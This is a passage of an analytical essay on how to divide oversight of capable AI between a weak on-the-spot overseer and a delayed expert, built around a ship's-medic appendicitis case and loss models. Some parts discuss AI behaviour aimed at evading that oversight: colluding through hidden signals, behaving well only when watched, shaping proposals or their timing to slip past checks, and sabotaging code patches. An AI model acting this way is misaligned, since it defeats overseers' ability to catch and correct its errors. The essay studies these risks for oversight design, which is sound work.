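# Weak immediate oversight versus strong delayed oversight of capable AI systems

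## The problem and the ways authority can be divided

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. It adds that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. Sometimes the person present can stop the system but cannot tell whether its reasoning is sound, and the experts who can tell are hours or days away. The question is then how to divide authority among the AI, the person present and the distant experts.

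Suppose a ship is four days from port, and a sailor has had worsening belly pain since morning. The ship's medic, who is not a doctor, takes the sailor's temperature, draws blood and holds an ultrasound probe where the software directs. An AI system analyzes the results, diagnoses appendicitis, and recommends starting antibiotics at once and staying on course. The medic sends the case to a surgeon ashore, who will answer in twelve hours.

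The case is invented but ordinary. *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* (Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero, 2026) reports that a single corpsman with one year's medical training provides all the care on a US Navy submarine. In one series of 360 patrols that it cites, appendicitis caused four of the 14 evacuations. Treating appendicitis without surgery fails in about 15% of submariners' cases, so even a correct recommendation would go wrong about that often. The recommendation might also be incorrect, because kidney stones, pancreatitis and a blocked bowel can all begin as belly pain. All three appear among the surgical problems in the submarine records, and antibiotics will not open a blocked bowel.

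The medic is the *present overseer*, the person on the spot who can stop or allow an action in time but cannot judge the reasoning behind it. The surgeon is the *qualified reviewer*, who can judge the reasoning but can be reached only after a delay. *Response time* is the time from sending the case to receiving a usable answer. If the surgeon writes back after twelve hours asking for a clearer ultrasound image, that reply does not count as a usable answer.

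Response time also determines whether an action is *reversible*, meaning that people can largely undo its harm if they correct it within that time. A first dose of antibiotic is mostly reversible, unless the patient is allergic. Sailing on for twelve hours, out of helicopter range, may not be reversible, though it would be if the surgeon were on the telephone and could respond immediately.

### Six powers

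The medic's "authority" over the treatment could mean any of several powers, which different parties can hold. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into initiation (making the proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They hypothesised that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial results of their decisions survive by keeping ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation. An AI that recommends a drug does not bear the results either. But Fama and Jensen also expected all four powers to be combined when the relevant knowledge belongs to one or a few people and is hard to pass on. The ship fits neither pattern neatly, because the surgeon knows what the pain could mean, the medic knows what the sailor looks like, and passing knowledge between them takes twelve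 hours.

Delay makes it necessary to split ratification further, into the power to authorise and the power to veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person who must approve an action a gate, and a person who can only block it a switch. They think the two roles differ in kind, whereas an older scale of automation puts them one step apart, at levels 5 and 6, and treats the difference as a small increase in the machine's independence. For example, if the radio fails and the surgeon's answer never comes, the sailor goes without the antibiotic if the surgeon must authorise it, but gets it if the surgeon can only veto it.

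The power to refuse and the power to approve can go to different parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a machine may learn to issue a responsible person's refusals at machine speed, while approvals stay with that person. On the ship, a second program could then block a dose above the maximum, but no program could release one.

Monitoring can also be divided into reviewing and revoking. Reviewing an action means judging it, either beforehand or afterwards. Revoking means withdrawing a permission, which is hard once work is under way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether revoking an agent's task stops calls already pending or in flight, or only later ones. For example, the surgeon might withdraw permission for the antibiotic when the medic has already loaded the next three doses into a pump.

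Authority over an AI system's decisions can be divided into six powers: to propose, authorise, veto, act, review and revoke. A model does not gain any of these powers by being right. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions, since a model can be fully confident in a decision it has no authority to make.

### Five arrangements

The basic ways of distributing these powers look like this on the ship:

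| Arrangement | Who authorises the antibiotic | Who can veto it in time | When the surgeon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for review | The surgeon | The surgeon or the medic | Before the first dose |
| Present overseer decides, AI advises | The medic | The medic | Later, if at all |
| Standing orders, review after the fact | Qualified people, in advance | The medic | After the first dose |
| Proceed unless countermanded | Nobody for this dose; the plan runs by default | The medic, and the surgeon until the deadline | Before the deadline, if the messages get through |
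| AI acts alone, with audit | Whoever put the AI in charge, in general terms | Nobody | At the next audit |

Under *hold for review*, nothing happens until the qualified reviewer authorises it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing software agents in companies, applies this rule to sensitive or irreversible operations such as permanently blocking a bank account. The agent can start the request, but a human must approve it, and if nobody answers in time the software ends the request or keeps holding it. This is usually acceptable for a bank, but an appendix may burst during a twelve-hour wait. Waiting is itself a choice of treatment, whose risks the surgeon has not yet reviewed.

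Letting the medic decide, with the AI as adviser, removes the wait. The medic can still choose *escalation*, which means passing a case to the qualified reviewer because the AI, a rule or the present overseer has flagged it. But the medic's approval may not add anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* asks, for every high-consequence action, whether a non-expert who approves it can understand what authority they are lending. Here the medic would need to understand that accepting the recommendation also means keeping the ship on course. Baum and Laux argue that people who must click "approve" on every decision, and do so without real judgment, are not overseers, even though each decision needs their click.

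*Standing orders* are permissions that qualified people write in advance, listing the actions someone may take without asking. Submarine corpsmen prescribe medicines under them. *Review after the fact* follows, in which the surgeon confirms, corrects or reverses what the medic did. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a rough equivalent for software agents, a filter that blocks the actions on one list, allows those on another and sends the rest to a human. Actions are sorted by how much damage they could do and whether it could be undone. The filter is partly meant to keep people from getting so many requests that they approve them by reflex.

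On the ship, an order might permit a particular antibiotic for suspected appendicitis. The doctors who wrote the order assessed the treatment but not this patient's diagnosis, which comes from the AI. If the patient actually has a blocked bowel, the AI has used a valid permission on the basis of a wrong diagnosis. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes the general point that limits set in advance are enough on their own only if the people setting them have specified every relevant situation.

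Under *proceed unless countermanded*, the medic announces the plan and carries it out unless the surgeon forbids it before a set time. Everything then depends on the set time. With a deadline of six hours and a response time of twelve, the surgeon's veto exists only on paper. With a deadline of thirteen hours the veto is real, but the sailor waits longer than under hold for review, and the one gain is that treatment still begins if the message or the reply goes astray. The arrangement seems better suited to response times that vary a good deal, or to actions that are some way off anyway, such as turning for port tomorrow. (Decision models can put numbers on all of this.)

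Finally, the AI could run the drip itself while the surgeon reads the logs at intervals. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous involvement. The reviewer can change how the system behaves in future, but not the decision already taken. Manheim and Homewood accept late correction where it is easy, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, and they note that some machinery, such as fuel injection in a car, runs too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. They do not think after-the-fact oversight is enough to prevent loss of control of an AI system. This arrangement might reasonably cover small adjustments to a drip, within fixed limits, but it should not cover the choice between antibiotics and turning the ship around.

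A ship doesn't need one arrangement for everything, and it makes sense to choose the arrangement separately for each action. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency without any input from the driver.

### What the person on the spot can judge

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the right intentions. A rested and conscientious medic meets all of them except knowledge, because they cannot tell whether the AI has given the blood count its proper weight or dismissed pancreatitis too soon.

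The medic may also fail to use the available knowledge. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the medic may press on the belly, find the pain in the wrong place for appendicitis, and blame a clumsy examination rather than doubt the machine's diagnosis. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The medic is tired, isolated and treating a frightened patient, and a warning in the manual does not change those conditions.

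Long use of an AI system may further weaken a person's ability to check it independently. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow the warning system's models. Similarly, a medic who learned from the AI what appendicitis looks like can still offer a second opinion, but it won't be entirely independent.

An AI that argues persuasively for a wrong answer is harder to guard against, because the natural remedy, asking it for reasons, gives it more room to persuade. Two rates measure how well an overseer copes. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals the overseer objects to, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right proposals the overseer objects to. Both are needed, because a medic who vetoes every treatment has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every treatment that would have been right.

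The medic still knows things that nobody else does, such as that the sailor has turned grey and stopped talking, that the ultrasound probe has a cracked cable and the last hour of images is mostly noise, or that the bag on the stand is not the one in the plan. The AI gets such facts only if a sensor or a person supplies them, and the surgeon is in nearly the same position. *The Use of Radio and Telemedicine by TMAS Centers* (Battineni, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the shore services that give medical advice to ships. It found that the doctor ashore generally doesn't see or speak with the patient, and instead hears about the case from the captain or an officer whose medical skills are quite limited. If the AI drafts that message, the surgeon learns about the sailor from the system whose judgment is in doubt. The medic's veto is therefore probably most useful on plain matters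 of fact and least useful on medical questions.

### Oversight and the power to intervene

Research on *scalable oversight* addresses the medic's lack of expertise. It seeks methods by which weaker supervisors can reliably supervise more capable AI systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it in nearly those terms. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help them evaluate stronger models. In process supervision, the supervisor checks each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for checking steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has a verifiable answer, and considers it premature to rank the methods for agents doing open-ended work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to research on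 how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in capability between the AI and its overseer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Scalable oversight methods address a weak judge's skill, but a judge who reaches the right verdict still needs the power to act on it in time. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control, in their usage, works beforehand or in real time to prevent failures. Oversight sets policy or reviews what has happened, so it prevents harm only when it triggers some form of control. Both can fail if harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react, even if that person is competent and has full legal authority.

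*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), however, holds that the powers of review and intervention are inseparable. That seems right as a design aim, but on the ship distance has already separated them, because only the surgeon can review treatment, and for twelve hours only the medic can intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. This fairly describes the surgeon's position when signing off treatment that finished the day before.

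Even a clear power to intervene may be less useful than it appears. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt in a safe state. A factory robot has such a state, but when a sailor is halfway through treatment for suspected appendicitis, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. The overseer would need medical knowledge to judge which is safer.

### How far the comparison with medics goes

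Much of the experience of working under delayed supervision comes from people such as ships' medics and submarine corpsmen. Some of it should transfer easily to AI. A twelve-hour delay in treating appendicitis does the same harm whoever proposed the treatment. Rules about who may authorise what have the same gaps, and corpsmen can check only what their skill allows, whether the advice comes from a surgeon or a machine. An important difference is that the less skilled person traditionally proposes a treatment and the more skilled one reviews it, whereas a capable AI proposing a treatment may be the most skilled party involved, possibly more skilled than the surgeon.

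A corpsman almost certainly wants the shipmate to live, and rules for corpsmen can rely on that. Researchers on AI control do not trust a model in the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites work by Greenblatt and others that treats a capable model as untrusted and tests ways of monitoring it, and work by Motwani and others showing that AI agents can collude through signals hidden from an overseer. A system with its own aims could behave well while a qualified overseer was within reach and wait to act on them until none was. A long record of medics behaving well under delayed review is therefore weak evidence that an AI would do the same.

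The faster a system acts, the more it does before a delayed overseer responds. During a twelve-hour wait for the surgeon's answer, a medic who makes one treatment decision an hour will make twelve, while a software agent taking one action a second will take 43,200. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They cite the creator of the programming agent Claude Code, who describes a stage at which hundreds to thousands of agents run at once while people monitor by exception.

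Those agents may also be copies of one another, in which case adding a second copy as a checker helps less than adding a second medic would. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a finding by Panickssery and others that a language model acting as evaluator recognises its own outputs and scores them higher than those of other models, and it suggests requiring the checker to run on a different model. Two copies of one model, given similar readings, will also quite possibly make the same mistake on the same night, which two medics on different ships would seldom do. A surgeon who sees only one of the cases would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

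## What decision models say about waiting, acting and vetoing

Whether to wait for the surgeon depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm errors and delays do, and how well the medic and the surgeon spot errors. The AI's proposal is wrong with probability p. A wrong action does harm L if nobody stops it, and each hour of delay does harm d, whether or not the proposal was right. The surgeon answers after T hours and catches a share r of the AI's errors. For simplicity, the surgeon never rejects a correct proposal. The medic catches a share h of the AI's errors and wrongly objects to a share f of its correct proposals. If the medic objects, the treatment is held until the surgeon answers.

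If the medic acts at once on everything the AI proposes, the expected loss per case is pL. If every case is held for review, the expected loss is dT from the delay plus p(1 − r)L from errors the surgeon misses. If only the medic's objections send cases to the surgeon, the expected loss has three parts. Errors the medic lets through add p(1 − h)L. The medic objects, rightly or wrongly, to a share ph + (1 − p)f of all cases, and each of these waits T hours, so delay adds [ph + (1 − p)f]dT. Errors the medic flags but the surgeon misses add ph(1 − r)L.

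In this invented example, the AI is wrong one time in ten, a wrong action does 100 units of harm, and each hour of delay does 1 unit. The strong overseer takes 12 hours and catches 80% of errors. The weak, immediate overseer objects to 30% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per case | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | pL | 10 |
| Hold every case | dT + p(1 − r)L | 14 |
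| Hold only if the medic objects | p(1 − h)L + [ph + (1 − p)f]dT + ph(1 − r)L | 9.04 |

Holding every case is the worst of the three options. It is better than acting at once only if dT is less than prL, which here means a response time under eight hours. The medic reduces the loss a little, even though they miss seven errors in ten and raise three false alarms for each correct one.

With a slightly worse medic, the loss is greater than it would be from acting at once. If the medic catches only 10% of errors and still objects to 10% of right proposals, the objections are no better than chance, and the loss rises to 10.4. The medic never finally refuses anything, so the extra loss comes entirely from the delays.

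In general, a right to object is worthwhile when the share of objections that are correct, multiplied by rL, exceeds dT. This product is the harm the surgeon can be expected to prevent in a flagged case, and dT is the loss from waiting for the answer. When the medic catches 30% of errors, a quarter of the objections are correct, so the expected harm prevented is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is more than the loss of 12 from waiting. Only a tenth are correct if the medic objects at random, which reduces the harm prevented to 0.1 × 80 = 8. The right to object breaks even when 12/80, or 15%, of objections are correct.

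The same calculation applies to the proposals the medic accepts. About 8% of those are wrong, so the surgeon's opinion on one is worth waiting about 6.4 hours for. If the surgeon can answer within that time, the ship should hold every case. If the answer takes between 6.4 and 20 hours, the ship should hold only the cases the medic objects to. Beyond 20 hours, no case is worth the wait, and the medic should go ahead. The medic's judgment therefore matters most in the middle range, at least if a wrong action can't be undone.

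### Harm that can be undone

Suppose instead that the wrong treatment does harm of 2 an hour until the surgeon reverses it, and the full 100 only if the surgeon misses the mistake. Acting first and reviewing later then has an expected loss of 0.1 × (0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 100), or 3.92. This is less than half the best figure in the table.

The surgeon misses the same errors before or after the first dose, so those errors don't affect the choice between review after the fact and hold for review. The choice depends on the harm done per hour until the surgeon responds. An hour of waiting does 1 unit of harm. An hour of treatment does 0.16 units on average, because there is an 8% chance that the treatment is an error the surgeon will later correct. Both harms grow in proportion to the response time, so its length doesn't change which option is better. A long delay is therefore not in itself a reason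 to hold a reversible action, provided that the harm stays reversible for that long.

Reversibility also makes the medic's objection a weaker reason to hold treatment. Holding treatment whenever the medic objects would reduce the loss only if more than 62.5% of the objections were correct, and with this medic it would raise the loss from 3.92 to 4.78. The medic would do better to start treatment and use the objection to move the case up the surgeon's queue.

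Economists have studied the opposite situation, in which an action can't be undone, since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop wild land. Someone who expects to learn more about what the land is worth should put extra value on leaving it alone for now, even if they are indifferent to risk. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real chance of learning something. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that, for a simple choice between developing and not developing, quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information. In the ship example, the surgeon's answer prevents an average of 8 units of harm per case when the action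 is irreversible. Keeping the option open is therefore worth at most 8 units, less than the 12 units of harm caused by waiting.

Leaving wild land alone keeps open the choice to develop or preserve it later, but a patient with suspected appendicitis may have a burst appendix by the time the ship acts. When both acting and waiting can close off options, irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting. Sometimes the ship can keep an option open without giving up much, for instance by staying within helicopter range until the surgeon answers.

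The model can also show when a "proceed unless countermanded" rule is worthwhile. Suppose half the answers arrive in two hours and half in twenty-two, so the average is still twelve. With a deadline just after two hours, the sailor loses 2 to delay, and the surgeon has a chance to stop errors in half the cases. The remaining errors add a loss of 6, for a total of 8, which is lower than any total in the table. Waiting until a deadline is worthwhile when the probability of an answer by then, times prL, exceeds the loss from waiting that long.

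### Formal and real authority

The model assumes that the medic actually controls the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, and each may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. A superior who learns this picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be riskier. In that case the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. An AI advising a medic who can't follow its reasoning is in much the same position.

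Suppose the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a share α of that. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she expects to gain EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide, and eαB + (1 − e)EB if she gives it to the subordinate. The difference is eE(1 − α)B, so the right to decide matters only when both are informed and they disagree, and it is worth very little to a superior who can rarely judge the decision. If the medic understands one case in ten, the AI understands nine in ten, and α is 0.9, moving the final say from the medic to the AI changes the medic's expected gain by less than 1% of B.

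This calculation assumes that effort is fixed, but much of Aghion and Tirole's argument is about effort. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so delegation encourages initiative. That presumably matters less for an AI, which can run the same analysis regardless of who has the final say.

Two of Aghion and Tirole's extensions carry over better. In the first, the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that the superior can verify it immediately, so she can withhold approval until she has seen evidence that rules out a harmful project. A medic who can't judge a diagnosis can still refuse to inject anything before seeing the sailor's allergy record. In the second, "contingent delegation", the subordinate starts without approval and the superior can stop the work later, at some loss. She stops it only when letting it continue would cause a greater loss.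 Review after the fact works this way, so the r in the loss model should count only errors that the surgeon notices and thinks worth reversing.

They also find that urgency leads to rubber-stamping. A superior who investigates before approving spends less time investigating when the project will soon lose its value. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares delegating a decision with asking a better-informed agent for advice. Delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. To illustrate this kind of model, suppose that the right dose of a drug is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an adviser knows it but always prefers a dose 10 higher, and harm grows with the square of the error. If the adviser decides, the dose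 is always 10 too high and the squared error is 100. If the principal decides after hearing unverifiable advice, she has to allow for exaggeration, and the most the adviser can credibly tell her is whether the right dose is above or below 30. She then gives 65 or 15, and the squared error averages about 308. Ignoring the adviser and giving 50 would be better than delegating only if the adviser's bias exceeded about 29.

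Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which seems to count against giving the medic one. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* disputes this. In its model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the agent from making low-quality proposals and these would otherwise be common enough. This benefit would appear in the loss model as a lower p, but a count of objections would miss it because the bad proposals are never made. Even the medic who objects at random would be worth having if the prospect of an objection cut the AI's error rate from 10% to 9.5%.

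*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that adding an intermediary can make advice work better than delegation for some range of disagreement. An intermediary with the opposite bias to the adviser's can filter the adviser's message so that more information gets through. An overcautious second program between the AI and the medic might conceivably play this role.

In models of this kind, the principal knows how biased the adviser is, but the medic doesn't know whether the AI on board shares the medic's aims or has hidden ones. The case for delegating to a well-informed AI that shares the medic's aims is strong, whereas hidden aims would create the extreme conflict in which a veto helps.

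### An AI that chooses when to ask

An AI may know better than the medic when its own proposal is doubtful, so it could decide which cases to refer. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game over many steps. At each step a pretrained system proposes an action. The AI then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment the human chooses to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Overman and Bayati give the human no way to override an AI that plays because they want to study what makes an AI defer voluntarily.

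Their main theorem states that if switching from asking to playing at some point makes the AI better off, it can't make the human worse off. It needs two conditions:

- The game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is one shared function, Φ, which changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected value whenever that player alone changes strategy. The AI's value is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's strategy, and the human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the AI's.
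- The human's separate term does not fall when the AI asks less often. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption, and it rules out a human who benefits simply from being asked.

When the AI switches to playing, its own separate term stays the same, so if the AI's value has gone up, Φ must have gone up. The human's value is Φ plus a term that has not fallen, so the human's value has risen too.

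The theorem's result depends almost entirely on its conditions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players identical rewards, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge makes the theorem straightforward. The theorem offers little reassurance about an AI whose aims are unknown. They also cover the case where each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ. The human's loss from the AI's switch is then at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so a small disagreement could do a lot of harm over a long mission.

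A second theorem concerns the least oversight needed for safety. The players share a penalty for unsafe actions and receive small penalties for asking and overseeing. If a safe joint strategy exists, then there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing further by changing strategy alone while staying safe.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a simulated grid by adding lava to routes an AI had learned. The simulated human could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. Training cut violations from about 15% to zero, with interventions on 28.2% of steps. They then built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and trained two language models, one as the assistant and one as the human. The assistant asked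 the human 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% of the time at safe points.

If an AI on the ship referred wrong and right proposals to the surgeon at those two rates, the expected loss would fall to about 3.7, compared with 9.04 when the medic chooses. This estimate is optimistic, partly because it is easier to recognise a risky kind of situation than one's own mistake. The experiment also involved no people, provided answers immediately, and was designed so that asking an attentive overseer made the risky step safe. The ship would also depend entirely on the AI being willing to ask.

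### Adjusting caution by results

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by the same two researchers, uses weaker overseers to restrain the AI instead of relying on its willingness to ask. The AI scores each possible action for usefulness. Several overseers also score the actions, along with a safe baseline such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for the baseline. The system picks the action for which usefulness minus λ times the penalty is highest, where λ sets how cautious the system is.

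After each decision, λ changes by a fixed step size times the difference between the observed loss and a target rate. With a target of 5%, a harmful result raises λ by 0.95 of a step and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05 of a step, so λ has no net change when one decision in twenty does harm. When λ is large enough, the method always selects the baseline, which is assumed to be harmless, so the rate of harm can't stay above the target indefinitely. After n decisions, the average loss is at most the target plus (K + 1)/n, where K depends on the starting value of λ and the step size. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

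Delay weakens the guarantee. If losses are discovered up to D decisions late, the bound after n decisions rises by D/n. For an AI that makes one decision an hour and is overseen by a surgeon who takes twelve hours to respond, this adds 12 percentage points after 100 decisions and 1.2 after 1,000. For a software agent that acts once a second under the same delay, the bound provides no guarantee for at least the first twelve hours.

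In one experiment, an AI agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from an agent with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project. With a target of choosing flawed patches 5% of the time, the system chose them 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12.0%. Always choosing the thorough patch solved 29.0%, but that patch had a flaw in 55% of cases.

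The method stayed close to its target, but the overseers' judgment seems to have added little. Choosing at random, with a 9% chance of picking the thorough patch and the minimal patch otherwise, would also have let through about 5% flawed patches and solved about 13.5% of the problems. But setting that 9% chance requires knowing the 55% figure in advance, while the method adjusts as it goes. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the method stayed within about two percentage points of its target.

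The second experiment used text games with human labels for unethical actions. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. When the target was 5%, violations slightly exceeded it, at 6.2%, perhaps because 100 steps were too few.

Overman and Bayati note that the method suits a long-run rate of harm better than rare catastrophes. The method also needs a baseline that does no harm, which the ship doesn't have.

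### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

If engineers halve the AI's error rate to 5% and the medic's skill stays the same, only about 14% of the medic's objections are correct, just below the 15% needed to break even. Letting the medic object now results in a loss of 5.12, compared with 5 for acting at once, so oversight that was useful before the AI improved is now slightly harmful.

The medic may well become less attentive too. If an employer pays a worker a bonus for each correct result, checking the AI's work changes the result only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. The reward for care is therefore proportional to p times the bonus, and if p falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus has to rise tenfold to keep the worker equally careful. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that for workers who are neutral about risk, the pay needed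 under any linear scheme grows at least as fast as 1/p. Under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Their work builds on a paper by Bastani and Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of that research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

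Medics aren't paid per error caught, and they care about their shipmates, so the argument about bonuses applies to them only loosely. But staying attentive takes effort even for a conscientious person with other duties, and other work supports a similar conclusion. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a high-performing algorithm can lead to worse combined results than a weaker one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. They also gave those predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, so reduced effort does not always mean blind trust. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi,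 2026) shows, in a model of rational workers, that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour. Two medics with nearly equal skill at verifying might therefore use the same AI in opposite ways.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for correcting them. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. This could work well for people who label data. Nobody should plant a false diagnosis in a real patient's treatment, so a ship would have to use drills based on past AI mistakes. Drills would help measure how often the medic catches errors, but a medic who knows it is a drill will probably look harder than usual.

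People can lose skill as well as attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn by dealing with the AI's failures and lose skill when the AI does the work. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn from failures, and γ is how fast unused skill erodes. If φ and γ are equal, that share is 91% when the AI fails one time in ten and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. If people also learn from checking correct outputs, the required share is lower, but it still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. On a ship, too few sailors fall ill for a medic to stay in training through real cases alone, so the model is an argument for practising without the AI.

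### When the assumptions fail

The loss model uses a single number for r, but the result depends on how often the surgeon catches the particular errors this AI makes. A noisy ultrasound that misleads the AI may also mislead the surgeon, and so may a message the AI drafted. Suppose r is 0.4 for these shared errors instead of 0.8. The medic's right to object is then no longer worthwhile, with a loss of 10.24, and holding every case has a loss of 18. Acting first and reviewing later has a loss of 6.96, nearly twice as much as before, but still the lowest of the options if the harm is reversible. If the surgeon gets the raw readings and questions the medic directly, the surgeon's mistakes are likely to be more independent of the AI's, which may help more than a faster reply.

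Nobody on the ship knows p either. With the other numbers as before and an irreversible action, the ship should act at once if the AI is wrong less than about 5.6% of the time, use the medic's objections up to about 18.5%, and hold every case above that. Experience on board won't settle which range applies. At 95% confidence, thirty correct recommendations in a row would rule out only error rates above about 9.5%. Ruling out rates above 5.6% would take 52 in a row. Few ships see that many suspected cases of appendicitis even over several years, so the estimate has to come from pooled records or from testing on land, where the patients and equipment may be different. The estimate would also be an average, and the AI might be far less reliable for the particular patient on board.

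If misjudging the error rate p could be disastrous, the size of L determines the choice. When L is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss is 32 from holding every case and 100 from acting at once, so holding for review is better even if the true error rate is well below the estimate.

The model also treats h and f as properties of the medic, when they depend partly on what the AI proposes. An AI that knew the rule and wanted to get its way could choose wrong proposals that look ordinary to a medic. The catch rate would fall towards zero while the false alarms continued, and the loss would rise to 11.08, worse than having no overseer. Even an AI that isn't scheming may learn to avoid objections without getting better at medicine, if developers train it on whether overseers accept its proposals.

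Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate may also gain by proposing a project late if the superior would dislike it, because she would have less time to check it. The superior might then treat lateness as a warning sign. An AI that controls when a case goes to the surgeon could likewise send it late to limit checking, so the medic or a fixed schedule should decide when to send it.

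The calibrated method allows for adversarial situations, but it can respond only to losses that someone discovers. An undiscovered flaw counts as a success and makes the system less cautious. Random review is harder to evade because the AI can't avoid it by making a proposal look ordinary. For irreversible actions, holding a random tenth of cases causes slightly more loss than it prevents, unless it also deters bad proposals. For reversible actions, the surgeon can review a random sample without delaying treatment.

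## Experiments with judges weaker than the AI

The loss model used assumed rates for the medic, who catches 30% of wrong proposals and objects to 10% of right ones. Experiments give some idea of whether such rates are realistic, but most researchers report only overall accuracy, which combines the two.

The experiments also cover three different tasks, and the ship's medic could be good at one and bad at another. Judging the conclusion would mean deciding whether the sailor has appendicitis. Checking a single fact would mean comparing the white-cell count in the AI's report with the one on the analyser's screen. Noticing that something is off would mean seeing that the AI's account has changed since noon, perhaps without knowing which version is right.

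### Judging the conclusion with one adviser

Researchers who study weak judges need questions that the judge can't answer but somebody else can, so that somebody can mark the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, and experts mark the work only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using questions with published answers.

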